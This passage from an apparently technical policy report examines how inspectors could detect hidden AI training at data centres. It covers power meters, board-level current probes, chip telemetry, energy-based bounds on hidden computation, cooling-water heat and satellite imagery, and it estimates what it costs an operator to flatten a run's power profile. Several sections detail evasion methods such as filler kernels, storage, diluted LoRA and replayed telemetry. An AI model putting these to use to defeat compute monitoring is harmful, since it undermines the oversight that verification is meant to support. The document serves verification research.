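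Taking two readings a second can also make a rhythm faster than 1 Hz appear as a slower one. The tracker can still follow this false frequency, but a meter that filters out fast changes before taking its readings would lose the rhythm altogether. Such a meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

Meta's routine instruments don't meet these requirements, because the monitoring system polls too slowly and the rack power supplies average over a full second. The sensors inside those supplies are fast enough, but an inspector could not trust them without checking both them and the software that handles their readings.

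The power path must not suppress the beat too strongly either. Halving the fluctuations in a band about 0.7 Hz wide lowered the tracker's detection rate by at most 2 percentage points. Suppressing them by 90–100% in a band centred between 1.0 and 1.2 Hz reduced detection to 45–63%. Kimpson and colleagues also calculated how much a low-pass filter, which is closer to how a battery behaves, would weaken the beat. They did not measure how many runs the tracker would detect through such a filter, so its tolerance of partial smoothing by storage is unknown.

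An energy store cannot smooth power changes that are too slow or too fast. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* estimates how long a store can cover a swing as τ ≈ E/ΔP, the usable energy divided by the size of the swing. A store with 8,000 J available for a chip that swings by 800 W can cover about 10 seconds, so slower changes pass through. Changes also pass through if they are faster than the store's power converter can respond to.

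An inspector might therefore need to search outside the tracker's range. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives step lengths of one to ten seconds for large runs, and steps longer than about 3.3 seconds repeat at a frequency below that range. The inspector could search these lower frequencies by using longer frames. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* reports that some runs also fluctuate at 5 to 30 Hz while computing. A meter would have to take more than 60 readings a second to record that whole range. Storage in the rack may smooth these faster changes first, so the inspector would still need a well-placed meter.

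### Filled dips and diluted runs

Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways of changing a training run to hide the regular rhythm in its power draw. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step kept the tracker from detecting the rhythm in most five-minute recordings, and it made learning much less efficient. Filling the dips in power and mixing in other work did not hide the rhythm in any recording at any setting tested, even when the dips were filled completely.

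That last result is odd, because a run with no dips should not have the usual beat. The cause may be that the simulation raises each dip towards the power drawn during computation in the same step, and that power still varies at random between steps, with a standard deviation of 5%. In a 100 MW cluster whose main run draws 90 MW, the load would still jump by several megawatts about once a second.

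Random steps of this kind produce stronger fluctuations at the low frequencies in the tracker's range than at the high ones. The tracker looks for any frequency that stays above the median, so it may have followed this slope in the spectrum instead of a beat. Kimpson and colleagues do not report which frequencies it followed in the filled runs. A filler or power floor that held every chip constantly at the same level would remove the random steps too, but they did not test this.

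The dilution test also differs from the mixed sites described earlier, because other training and fine-tuning jobs make up the rest of the load as the large run's share falls from 90% to as little as 20%. Those jobs have regular power swings of their own, which may have helped to trigger the alarm. The test therefore does not show whether the tracker could detect a training run that used a fifth of a site's power while serving used the rest.

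A rough calculation from the model's figures suggests that whether the tracker detects a training run depends on how the serving is organised. Suppose a training run uses 20 MW of a 100 MW site and its power drops by 30%. If the other 80 MW goes to one serving system that fluctuates as a unit, as the model assumes, serving produces at least three times as much fluctuating power as training in the beat's narrow frequency range, so the tracker would probably miss the run. If 100 independent systems share the serving, their fluctuations largely cancel, and the beat is at least ten times as strong as the serving fluctuations around it.

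In a separate test, Kimpson and colleagues applied three classifiers to runs that made up half the load on a meter, with unrelated work making up the rest. All three classifiers caught every run. This is more encouraging for mixed sites, but these classifiers used more features of the power curve than the tracker does, and a run that makes up half the load is much easier to find than one that makes up a fifth.

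### A measurement to settle the question

Meta's claim that its filler "completely mitigated" the training pulses may be compatible with the simulated result, because Meta only needed the swings to be safe, whereas the tracker can detect a weak pattern if it stands out from its surroundings. Meta's paper also does not specify which meter produced the chart or how often it took readings. If the data came from the rack power supplies, their one-second averaging would have hidden a one-second beat with or without the filler.

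In a low-noise recording, even a very small beat left over after smoothing might be detectable. The simulated meter has random noise of 4 W for a chip that peaks at 850 W. At that noise level, a leftover beat with an amplitude of 2 W, about 0.2% of the chip's peak power, would be 10 to 20 times as strong as the meter noise at the same frequency. At a real site, other equipment would probably set the detection limit, and the simulation can't be used to estimate how much that equipment would hide.

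The most useful test would record one large training run twice, first with the filler off and then with it on, using meters at the board, rack input and switchboard at the same time. Each meter would need to take at least ten readings a second without averaging them over long periods. The site should then run normal serving for several hours so that the researchers could set a realistic threshold. Comparing the three metering points would also show how much of the power fluctuation the power path removes. The simulation assumes it removes none.

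Kimpson and colleagues plan to study real training on many GPUs but do not yet have the hardware. Public data fill only part of this gap. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) provides detailed power recordings of fine-tuning and inference on individual GPUs, which could help replace the serving fluctuations that Kimpson and colleagues assumed. The paper describes the available data on AI power dynamics as limited, and recordings from single chips leave out the switchboards, cooling and storage that affect a facility meter's readings.

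### When storage flattens the load completely

Kimpson and colleagues did not test the tracker against storage large enough to remove the entire swing. They accept that such storage would erase the training pattern from any meter upstream of it, without slowing the run. The operator would have to pay for wear, energy losses and power electronics that could handle the full swing, but might need the equipment anyway to protect the grid.

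They propose two remedies. The verifier can put a meter between the store and the chips, where the load still swings, or on the store's own cable, where the current must swing to compensate. Combined with a meter at the grid connection, the second remedy also lets the verifier calculate what the chips draw:

power drawn by the chips = power from the grid + power from the store

For the 100 MW cluster with an 80% drop, this gives 76 + 24 = 100 MW while the chips compute and 76 − 56 = 20 MW while they communicate. Equipment losses would make the real sum slightly different. The meters also need accurately synchronised clocks, since a delay of a tenth of a second would create false spikes whenever the load changed.

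The number of meters gives a rough idea of the cost. This table applies both remedies to a site of the same size and layout as Meta's.

| Where the storage is | Meters between store and chips | Meters on the store |
|---|---|---|
| At the grid connection | 60, at the main switchboards, or fewer on the cables feeding the buildings | One or a few, on the battery's main cables |
| At each rack's input | About 2,300, on the cables into the racks | About 2,300, inside the storage units |
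| Inside the rack's power supplies | About 2,300 on the racks' direct-current side, or more on individual trays | Impractical without redesigned power supplies |

A meter on the site battery is the cheaper option. It needs no access to the computing halls and records nothing directly from the servers. However, the verifier must know about every energy store, because an operator could add a second battery elsewhere and the meter on the first would then miss part of the load's pattern. The battery may also do other jobs, such as supporting the grid during a fault, that also change its current.

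A meter between the battery and the chips records the chips' load regardless of what the battery or any storage further upstream is doing. The operator could still defeat it with hidden storage on the chip side or a cable that bypasses the meter. If the verifier can afford all three meters (at the grid, on the battery, and between the battery and the chips), it can check that their readings add up. A persistent mismatch would point to faulty equipment or an undeclared source or store of power between the meters.

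Verifiers can measure the unsmoothed load most easily when the storage is at the grid connection. In simulations by You and colleagues, storage there cut the frequency swings of all the monitored generators by more than 80% on a grid with seven 50 MW data centres. But Jensen and colleagues argue for storage at the racks, partly because operators can buy it as the site grows, while a site battery has to be large enough for the expected peak from the start. They also warn that a single central battery could fail and expose the grid to every swing at once. If operators put storage at the racks, verifiers will need many more meters.

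### Storage inside the rack

The position of the storage matters most when it is inside the rack's power supply, because a meter on the cable into the rack then records only the smoothed power. NVIDIA's GB300 has its capacitors there, and *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) proposes a supply that would act as a low-pass filter for any training load. The capacitors' current flows inside the supply's casing, where an inspector could not clamp a sensor without opening or redesigning the supply.

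The verifier could instead measure the direct current on its way to the servers. In Meta's Catalina rack, which can deliver 93.5 kW, the computing trays clip onto a metal bar at about 48 volts. At full power the bar would carry nearly 2,000 amperes, so the sensor would have to be much larger than a board-level probe. A sensor on each of the rack's 18 computing trays would handle a smaller current and measure just two GPUs, but the site would need about 41,500 of these sensors.

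Sensors inside racks are also harder to protect. Arnold and Bowman describe procedures in which technicians replace a tray after a coolant leak, and each such repair could require breaking and replacing a seal. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures as an unsolved engineering problem. A room of a few switchboards is much easier to lock and inspect than thousands of racks that staff open for maintenance.

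A closer sensor also poses more risk to the operator. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites earlier work in which outsiders used a GPU's magnetic emissions to recover details of a model's design. A sensor that took millions of readings a second might expose similar secrets. But the tracker works with as few as two readings a second, so the operator and inspectors could agree on a rack sensor whose hardware cannot record much faster than that. Such a sensor would be too slow to detect the mark of the optimiser update.

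A verifier may not have to fit a sensor to every rack. If a synchronous run used a tenth of the racks and the verifier metered 50 racks chosen at random, the chance of missing all of the run's racks would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. An operator who knew which racks had sensors could keep the run away from them, so the verifier would have to move the sensors unpredictably or fit every rack with an identical sealed case, most of which would be empty.

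Metering several racks might also help inspectors estimate the size of a run. In a synchronous run, one slow component delays every chip, so the beat in the power draw should drift in the same way at every participating rack. If 40 of 50 metered racks showed the same drift for hours, the run would probably be using about 80% of the site. Nobody has tested this on a real cluster, and it would work less well for training methods in which groups of chips aren't synchronized with each other.

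### Innocent loads with a similar beat

Even a perfectly placed meter measures a pattern in the power draw, and activities other than training can produce the same pattern. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that were not training and tested three classifiers on them, including one that combined eight features of the power curve. Every classifier flagged each of the five loads as training in at least 97% of recordings.

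| Load | How it resembles training |
|---|---|
| Training steps whose results the computer discards | Identical apart from the discarded result |
| Gradient calculations without an optimiser update | Repeats a similar cycle with a shallower swing |
| A repeated calculation unrelated to AI | Alternates between high and low power with gradual changes |
| A power controller that oscillates | Switches between two levels at 0.4 Hz |
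| Serving with requests in regular waves | Rises and falls at 0.9 Hz |

A more sophisticated classifier would not help, because no method that has only the power readings can distinguish two loads with the same power pattern. A faster meter cannot help with the discarded training steps either, since they include the optimiser update. Kimpson and colleagues worry less about those steps than about the innocent loads, because a dishonest operator would have no reason to imitate the activity it was hiding.

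Some of these patterns occur in practice. The power controller on a single A100 produced fluctuations at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. These should matter less at a large site, because the controllers on separate cards are not synchronised and their fluctuations would mostly cancel.

Batch inference is a more likely source of false alarms. Groups of chips that evaluate a model or answer a large file of requests may repeat the same calculation and exchange data at regular intervals. Servers that only process prompts may do the same if they are constantly busy. At a site that fills quiet hours with this work, an inspector could get an alarm every night even if no training is happening.

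Gravitational-wave astronomers keep a list of frequencies at which their own instruments produce false signals. A verifier could make a similar list for each data centre, but would need access to the equipment. If the verifier ignored alarms at the listed frequencies, an operator who knew the list could hide a training run by shifting its power fluctuations to one of them. It would be safer to treat an alarm at a listed frequency as a reason to check the declared source. If that source is a batch job, for example, the verifier could ask the operator to pause it and see whether the signal stops.

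If the agreement permits small training runs, the inspector also has to establish the size of the run that triggered an alarm. The beat's strength is a poor guide, because a small job with deep dips can produce the same swing as a large one with shallow dips. Total power draw doesn't establish the size either. In their paper on covert computing, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that in the worst case, an inspector with a power record from A100s could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most work the chips could have done at their declared numerical precision.

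## Power and heat evidence that remains after smoothing

An operator can remove the one-second beat from a facility meter's readings and still leave other evidence of training. Some of it is in changes of current much faster than the beat, which only a probe next to the chip can record. The rest is in averages over minutes, hours or weeks, which capacitors and filler cannot flatten.

### Fast changes on the chip's supply cable

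Gargiulo and Kulp's board-level probe is a Rogowski coil, a loop around the cable that responds to changes in current. It records only changes faster than about 34 Hz, so it cannot measure average power or the slow rise and fall of the beat. It does record the ripple in the current, whose strength and frequencies depend on the calculation the chip is doing.

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work on one H200, taking about 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 open-weight language models, each processing prompts and training in three different ways, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI, including an idle chip. For each recording, they calculated 30 numbers that don't depend on the absolute size of the current. Most of these describe how the ripple is spread across frequencies.

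A random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, then classified the work as AI or not, and any AI work as training or not. It was right 97% of the time on models that were new to it, compared with 55% for always labelling the work "training".

During the optimiser update, the ripple briefly becomes much weaker and shifts towards lower frequencies. This is the clearest mark of training, and it does not occur in serving.

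Energy storage upstream of the board leaves this evidence intact, because the chip's cable still carries whatever current the board draws. Capacitors on the board absorb some of the fastest changes, but the recordings already include their effect.

The probe could also be much slower, since the classifier was still right 95% of the time with only 38,000 readings a second. The phases of a training step differ most below 200 Hz, so an even slower probe might work, although Gargiulo and Kulp did not test one. An operator worried that a fast probe could reveal a model's design might find a slower one easier to accept.

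They also made 680 recordings of training disguised as serving, using four methods that all slowed the training. The table gives the share of recordings that the classifier identified as training, as 95% intervals across the 17 models.

| Type of recording | Classifier trained on ordinary work only | Classifier also trained on the other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 94–100% | 100% |
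| Three disguises of full training | 74–100% | 99–100% |
| A diluted form of LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an extra detection rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

Diluted LoRA is hard to detect because the optimiser update occupies only about 1% of the recording, too little to change measurements averaged over five seconds. The extra rule flags a single deep drop in the ripple with the right mix of frequencies. It caused no false alarms on the recordings used to set its threshold, but some on recordings held back for testing. LoRA trains only a small add-on to the model, which also limits what a hidden run can achieve.

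These results come from a single GPU and models of at most 21 billion parameters, and the serving recordings contained only prompt processing. Token generation might be harder to tell apart from the optimiser update, because memory speed limits both. Kimpson's later declared-work check, also on an H200, did include token generation and still flagged nearly all the hidden training.

### Whether a filler could hide the update

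A filler kernel runs on the same chip as the training job, so the probe records their combined current. The effect can only be inferred, because no published study appears to have recorded the two together at the board.

Meta's filler barely uses memory, so it could probably keep running through the optimiser update. It is meant to hold up average power, which a Rogowski coil cannot measure, but its repeated multiplications would add their own ripple and make the quiet interval less quiet. The extra rule for diluted LoRA would be affected most, because it depends on how deep the drop is. The main classifier might be affected less, since the filler's ripple need not resemble that of a forward pass.

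A power floor raises the same question, and the answer depends on how the chip burns the extra power.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded several kinds of repeated matrix multiplication as examples of non-AI work. These probably resemble a filler running alone. An easy first test would be to run one of them beside a training job and measure with the same probe. If the filler hid the update, honest operators who run it to protect the grid would hide the update too. The verifier would then lose the clearest sign of training at the metering point that batteries affect least.

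### Readings from inside the chip

Accelerators report several quantities that a power probe cannot measure, such as how much memory a job is using. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests how well nine accelerator readings reveal training when sampled once a second. The readings are power, temperature, memory in use, two measures of utilisation, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of the server.

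Researchers collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models for a classifier that detects AI training. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. Across the whole collection, it was right 98.2% of the time, but it also flagged 3.06% of the work that was not training. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips and no training might have about 300 chips under suspicion at any moment.

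The 98.2% figure is too optimistic for an inspector facing a new disguise, because the classifier had learned from other runs of the same disguises. When Rahman and Tajdari withheld one family of disguises at a time from training, average accuracy fell to 92.2%. The hardest disguises came from an evader who had studied the classifier's inner workings, and the classifier caught 43–87% of them. Disguised jobs spread over up to eight GPUs were easier to catch, with at least 99.6% detected, partly because exchanging data left traces on each chip.

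Smoothing probably removes only part of this evidence. The classifier takes one reading a second, which is too slow to follow a one-second beat reliably, and it also uses slower patterns, such as how memory use rises and then levels off when a job starts. A filler would change the power and utilisation readings, but if it works only in the chip's registers, as Meta's does, memory use and data traffic should stay much the same. How much accuracy the classifier would lose is unknown.

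Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy is the hardest clue for an evader to suppress. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much as running only the forward pass on them. However, the nine readings do not include a token count. A chip can use as much energy as it would in training by serving three times as many tokens, or by filling its gaps with dummy work. The argument helps a verifier only if the verifier has a reliable count of the tokens served.

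A separate study, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, trained a detector only on examples of Llama models being trained. The detector classified the training of Qwen models, another family, as similar. Inference and the training of an image model were clearly different, while the training of BERT, an older type of language model, was closer to the boundary. Such a detector could help an operator prove that it is training what it declared, but this test also used only one GPU.

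All of this assumes that the readings are honest. A cloud company monitoring its customers can often rely on them, because customers do not control the host machine. An inspector monitoring the company itself cannot. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari say the chips would need three protections:

- A tamper-resistant path from the sensors to the monitoring software, so the operator cannot substitute its own values.
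- Signatures made with a key stored in hardware, plus a one-time number in each message to stop the operator replaying old readings.
- Secure boot, which checks that nobody has altered the monitoring software.

Kimpson and colleagues say the necessary read paths and monitoring firmware do not exist yet. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores an alternative for verifiers who trust neither the chip nor its server. The method runs small test computations and measures how their timing changes when other work competes for the hardware. Filler work would presumably compete for it too, so a delay might show that the chip was busy but not what it was doing.

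A verifier could also compare the reported power with readings from a trusted meter. Rahman and Tajdari checked their readings on a desktop computer this way, using a smart plug. At a data centre, the comparison could catch an operator who replayed readings from a job with a different power curve. Smoothing would probably weaken this check, because if a power floor holds every chip near the same level, a recording of almost any permitted job would match the meter's readings.

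### How much computation the energy total can hide

In an early survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggested using a data centre's energy use to estimate how many operations it had performed. They warned that the estimate might be accurate enough to reveal only large violations. Kimpson and colleagues have since calculated how much work a chip could hide from a perfect energy meter.

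In this model, the operator declares a number of operations, and the verifier accepts that the chip performed them. The measured energy covers this declared work, any hidden work, and overhead such as the power an idle chip draws. The operator passes the check if the declared work and overhead alone could have used the same total energy.

Two things limit the hidden work. It can use no more energy than the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive honest run. It must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In symbols:

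β = min { [h(r_max − r_min) + ΔE₀ / C_max] / r_hid , γ(1 − h) }

- β is the largest amount of hidden work the meter cannot rule out, as a fraction of C_max.
- C_max is the number of operations the chip could perform in the period at its declared numerical precision.
- h is the declared work as a fraction of C_max.
- r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest energy costs of a declared operation.
- ΔE₀ is the width of the range in which the overhead energy may lie.
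- r_hid is the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation.
- γ is the speed of hidden operations relative to declared ones. It can exceed 1 if the hidden work uses lower precision, and β can then exceed 1 as well.

On an A100, a declared 16-bit operation cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. A hidden 8-bit operation cost as little as 0.51 picojoules, and the chip's published peak speed is twice as high for 8-bit work. The overhead could vary by 41.2 W, or 0.132 picojoules per operation at the peak 16-bit speed. When the declared work takes up 42% of capacity, the two limits are equal:

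- Energy: (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.132) / 0.51 ≈ 1.16
- Time: 2 × (1 − 0.42) = 1.16

The worst case is 1.16, because one of the limits is tighter with either more or less declared work. Perhaps no real run can reach all the extremes at once, so Kimpson and colleagues also built a run that did its declared work with less energy and used the energy saved for hidden operations. It passed the energy check while hiding 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The most an A100 could hide from this check is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

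Useful training would be harder to hide because it uses more energy per operation. The lowest-energy hidden operations in the measurements multiplied zeros, which achieves nothing. Operations in an 8-bit version of a real language model used at least 2.53 picojoules each, about five times as much. This is one reason the bound falls so far when the verifier can make stronger assumptions.

| What the verifier knows or assumes, added step by step | Largest hidden work |
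|---|---|
| The numerical precision of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it under the same conditions | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in the measured language model | 0.071 |
| The chip never had the low overhead of a cold, unused card | 0.059 |

Rerunning the work helps only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, because faster clocks require higher voltages, which increase the energy needed for each operation. Otherwise, the bound stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of establishing the clock speed is ready for use, so an inspector could not reach 0.059 today. That figure also assumes that the verifier's hardware and the operator's use nearly the same energy for the same work, an assumption they checked only on chips of the same model.

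At peak 16-bit speed, a site with 10,000 A100s could perform about 8.1 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. If the single-chip results applied to every chip, the worst case would leave room for 9.4 × 10²⁴ hidden operations in that time, and the strictest case for 4.8 × 10²³. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposed treaties that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The bound would be useless for enforcing the lowest limit in the worst case, and even in the strictest case it would leave enough room for a violation after about two months. Kimpson and colleagues have not extended their bound to many chips, so these totals are only illustrative.

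Storage wastes too little energy to matter here, but declared filler is a bigger problem. Kimpson and colleagues did not study filler, but their formula implies that it widens the range of energy use that honest work can explain, because any uncertainty the verifier has about the filler's power use adds to ΔE₀.

If the operator declares a filler on an A100 that could have drawn anything from 0 to 50 W on average, the overhead range grows by 50 W. The worst case then rises only from 1.16 to 1.31, but the strictest case doubles, from 0.059 to 0.12. Filler therefore causes the largest proportional increase when the other checks are working well. Testing some of the chips with the filler switched off would narrow the range again.

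### Heat in the cooling water

Because nearly all of a data centre's electricity becomes heat, an inspector at a liquid-cooled site can estimate the load from the flow and temperature of the cooling water:

heat removed = mass of water per second × 4,186 J per kg per °C × temperature rise

An inspector needs both the flow rate and the temperature rise of the cooling water to calculate how much heat it removes. For example, 2,400 kg of water a second, warming by 10 °C, removes about 100 MW. If the operator doubles the flow, the water warms by only 5 °C but removes the same heat. *iDataCool* (2013), which describes a small computing cluster cooled with hot water, reports that its operators could set the temperature difference, usually about 5 °C, by adjusting the flow. Some heat also escaped through imperfect insulation.

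Large computing sites already keep such records. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) uses data from Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The data include water temperatures and the flow and heat load in each branch of the cooling system. *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (2024) also models Frontier, and uses the heat removed by the water to calculate how much power reached the cooling units. A verifier could do the same calculation, preferably with its own sensors.

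The water temperature cannot rise and fall with each training step, because everything between the transistors and the water takes time to warm up and cool down. *HeatCache* (2026) models a liquid-cooled GPU as a chain of four heat stores: the chip, its package, the coolant and the radiator. Each one smooths out the changes it receives from the one before.

Laptop measurements give a rough idea of how far a chip's heat output lags behind its power use. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) reports time constants of 20 and 45 seconds for an Apple M5 chip running two different workloads continuously. The time constant is the time the chip takes to complete about 63% of a temperature change. If the time constant is τ and power rises and falls in cycles of length T, the heat leaving the chip retains a fraction 1/√(1 + (2πτ/T)²) of the power swing.

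| Length of the power cycle | Share remaining, τ = 20 s | Share remaining, τ = 45 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 22 seconds | 17% | 8% |
| 10 minutes | 98% | 90% |

If the chips in the hypothetical 100 MW cluster behaved like the laptop under the first workload, an 80 MW power swing once a second would change the heat leaving them by only about 0.6 MW. The coolant and pipes would reduce this further before the water reached a sensor at the cooling plant. A liquid-cooled accelerator may respond faster than a laptop, but even with a time constant of 5 seconds, only about 3% of the swing would remain. Smoothing therefore removes very little from a heat record, because little of the once-a-second swing would appear there even without smoothing.

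Job starts and stops are slow enough to remain visible after smoothing. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that the load can go from idle to full power in two or three seconds, before an ordinary cooling controller has reacted. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) simulated a cooling plant that uses outdoor fans to shed heat. When the computing load changed abruptly at midnight, the fans briefly overcooled the water, and the supply temperature took up to about 7 minutes to settle. Disturbances of more than 0.1 °C appeared only on the 31 days when the load changed level.

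An inspector might use such disturbances to date the start or end of a large job. At a real plant, weather and maintenance would disturb the temperature too. Gradual power ramps would give the fans more time to adjust, so a smoothed start would disturb the temperature less, although total heat would still rise.

The paper on job classes also proposes a cooling system that adjusts the coolant before a job's power rises. The scheduler would send it the type of job, the number of GPUs and the expected duration. At such a site, an inspector could compare the scheduler's record of jobs with the operator's declaration. But both would come from the operator, so agreement between them would prove little.

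A heat record may be most useful as a check on the electricity meters. Suppose the meters on a site's supply cables record 80 MW for a week while the cooling system removes 100 MW. The other 20 MW must have come from an unmetered source, such as a hidden cable or a generator. A battery with a capacity of 624 MWh, the estimate for Colossus, could supply 20 MW for about 31 hours, but not for the whole week.

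The check is too coarse to find small amounts of hidden power. If the coolant warms by 5 °C, an error of 0.1 °C in the measured temperature difference changes the result by 2%, or 2 MW on a 100 MW site. The inspector would also have to measure any heat that leaves with the air. Like total energy, the heat shows how much power the chips used but not what they used it for.

### Heat and exhaust from a distance

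An inspector without access to a site has to rely on satellites, aircraft or the electricity network. Wasil and colleagues considered infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because computing hardware gives off heat that is difficult to mask. They acknowledged that an operator could try to hide the heat by building underground or releasing it into a large body of water.

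Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, discuss thermal images from two satellites, Landsat-8, with a resolution of 100 m, and HotSat-2, with a resolution of 3.5 m. Clouds leave gaps in the record. The paper concludes that satellites are unlikely to detect heat from an underwater data centre except in shallow, calm water, and that they have a better chance of detecting the ships and equipment needed to build it.

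According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre on land with 10,000 H100s could fit into about 2,000 m². That is a fifth of one 100 m by 100 m pixel in a Landsat image, so the building's heat would blend with that of its surroundings. At 3.5 m resolution, the building would cover about 160 pixels. The sharper image would show where heat leaves the building, but probably little about how many chips are inside.

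Ordinary images may reveal more than thermal ones. A 10 MW site needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 kW the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container. Their evidence comes from a single open analysis of sites that nobody had tried to hide.

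Exhaust can also reveal a large site that generates its own electricity. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite to measure pollution from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, a Memphis data centre with about 770,000 GPUs and a demand of nearly 1 GW. The satellite takes hourly readings, each covering an area of 2 by 4.5 km. This method would miss a site that draws its power from the grid. The emissions indicate how much fuel the plant burns in total, including any fuel burned to power filler.

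None of these remote methods identifies the workload. A thermal image is a snapshot, and even a continuous thermal record would show only the average load. Electricity records don't identify the workload either. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a steady 10 MW load could belong to a smelter, a chemical plant or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. It could also belong to an ordinary data centre, since by one estimate 335 to 1,325 of them worldwide exceed 10 MW.

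Remote evidence is most useful for finding undeclared sites. If a treaty required countries to declare every data centre above 10 MW, an undeclared 50 MW site would break the rules whether its chips were training, serving users or running filler, so inspectors could demand access without knowing the workload.

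## What it costs to flatten a training run's profile

An operator can pay for a flat power profile in four ways:

- Electricity, which filler burns and storage loses as heat.
- Equipment, such as batteries and power converters, which wears out.
- Throughput cost, the extra time needed to process the same training data.
- Learning cost, the extra data or computation needed to reach the same loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the real text.

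A method can be free on one of these and expensive on another.

| Method | Electricity | Equipment | Throughput cost | Learning cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler or power floor | High | None | Low | None |
| Storage | Low | High, unless the site already owns it | None | None |
| Idle time between steps | Some, as idle chips still draw power | None | High | None |
| Irregular steps | Rises with the learning cost | None | None | High |
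| Groups that train independently | Little change | None | Low or negative | Low in tests so far |

Filler runs while the chip would otherwise be waiting, so it uses electricity but barely delays the job. Storage doesn't affect the chip's work. Idle time needs no new equipment, but it leaves expensive accelerators unused. Irregular steps keep every chip busy on real training data and don't change the number of tokens per second, but the model learns less from the same data, which becomes apparent only later.

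The slowdowns from lower throughput and less efficient learning multiply. A run that takes 50% longer per token and needs 93% more data takes about 2.9 times as long overall (1.5 × 1.93).

### The electricity bill for filler

Meta's filler can draw nearly 800 W on each of the site's 83,000 accelerators. Suppose it ran at that level for 30% of the time, the share of each step that the hypothetical cluster spends exchanging gradients, and that electricity cost $60 per MWh:

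- 83,000 × 0.8 kW × 0.3 ≈ 19.9 MW on average
- 19.9 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 174 GWh a year
- 174 GWh × $60 per MWh ≈ $10.5 million a year

This is roughly an upper bound, though it excludes the cost of removing the extra heat. A chip limited to 1,020 W needs 816 W of filler if its power drops by 80%, but only 306 W if it drops by 30%. The smaller drop lowers the cost to about $4 million. For a gigawatt site, the upper bound scales to about $70 million, which fits the estimate of tens of millions by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

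Meta does not publish the value of the cluster's output, but it presumably expected the chips to earn back their cost, so the price of the hardware gives a rough minimum. At the $30,000 per GPU that Baker and colleagues assume, the accelerators cost $2.5 billion, or $500 million a year over a five-year life. The filler's electricity adds about 2% to that. The slowdown could cost more than the electricity, because Meta says the filler reduces performance by up to 3%, and 3% of $500 million is $15 million.

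Filler can also use up scarce power capacity. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* explains that circuit breakers tolerate short surges, so in effect they limit average power. One of Meta's power panels can run 10% over its rating for 17 minutes before its breaker trips. The number of chips a site can hold therefore depends partly on their average power, which filler raises.

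For the 100 MW cluster with a 30% drop, a 90% power floor raises the average from 91 to 97 MW. At a site limited by average power, the operator would have to install about 6% fewer chips. The cluster has roughly 100,000 chips, worth $600 million a year on the same assumptions, so the lost capacity would be worth about $37 million a year, compared with $3 million for the extra electricity.

### What storage costs

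A battery's price depends both on how much energy it holds and on how fast it can deliver that energy. Cole, Ramasamy and Turan (2025), in *Cost Projections for Utility-Scale Battery Storage*, estimated 2024 prices in the United States at $241 per kWh of energy and $372 per kW of power. The total cost per kW is therefore:

$372 + $241 × hours of storage

Smoothing power swings that repeat every second takes very little energy but a lot of power. The table gives the cost of energy storage for the 100 MW cluster. It assumes a one-hour battery, because cells that held only the energy of one training step could not deliver tens of megawatts.

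| | 30% drop | 80% drop |
|---|---|---|
| Energy stored in each step | 1.75 kWh | 4.7 kWh |
| Price of that much energy capacity | $420 | $1,100 |
| Power the store must handle | 21 MW | 56 MW |
| Price of that much power capacity | $7.8 million | $20.8 million |
| Price of a one-hour battery, including power equipment | $12.9 million | $34.3 million |
| Electricity lost each year, at 85% efficiency | $0.6 million | $1.6 million |
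| Extra electricity each year for a 90% power floor instead | $3.2 million | $11.0 million |

Using the rack battery that Jensen and colleagues built would cost nearly the same. At $0.35 per watt, 100 MW of these batteries would cost $35 million, about 1% of the price of the accelerators. For the deeper drop, the one-hour battery would save enough electricity compared with the power floor to pay for itself in about four years.

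Cole and colleagues acknowledge their starting price is higher than many current estimates. Their formula gives $85 million for a 100 MW battery that lasts two hours. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate $38 million to $80 million, using 2024 figures from the investment bank Lazard.

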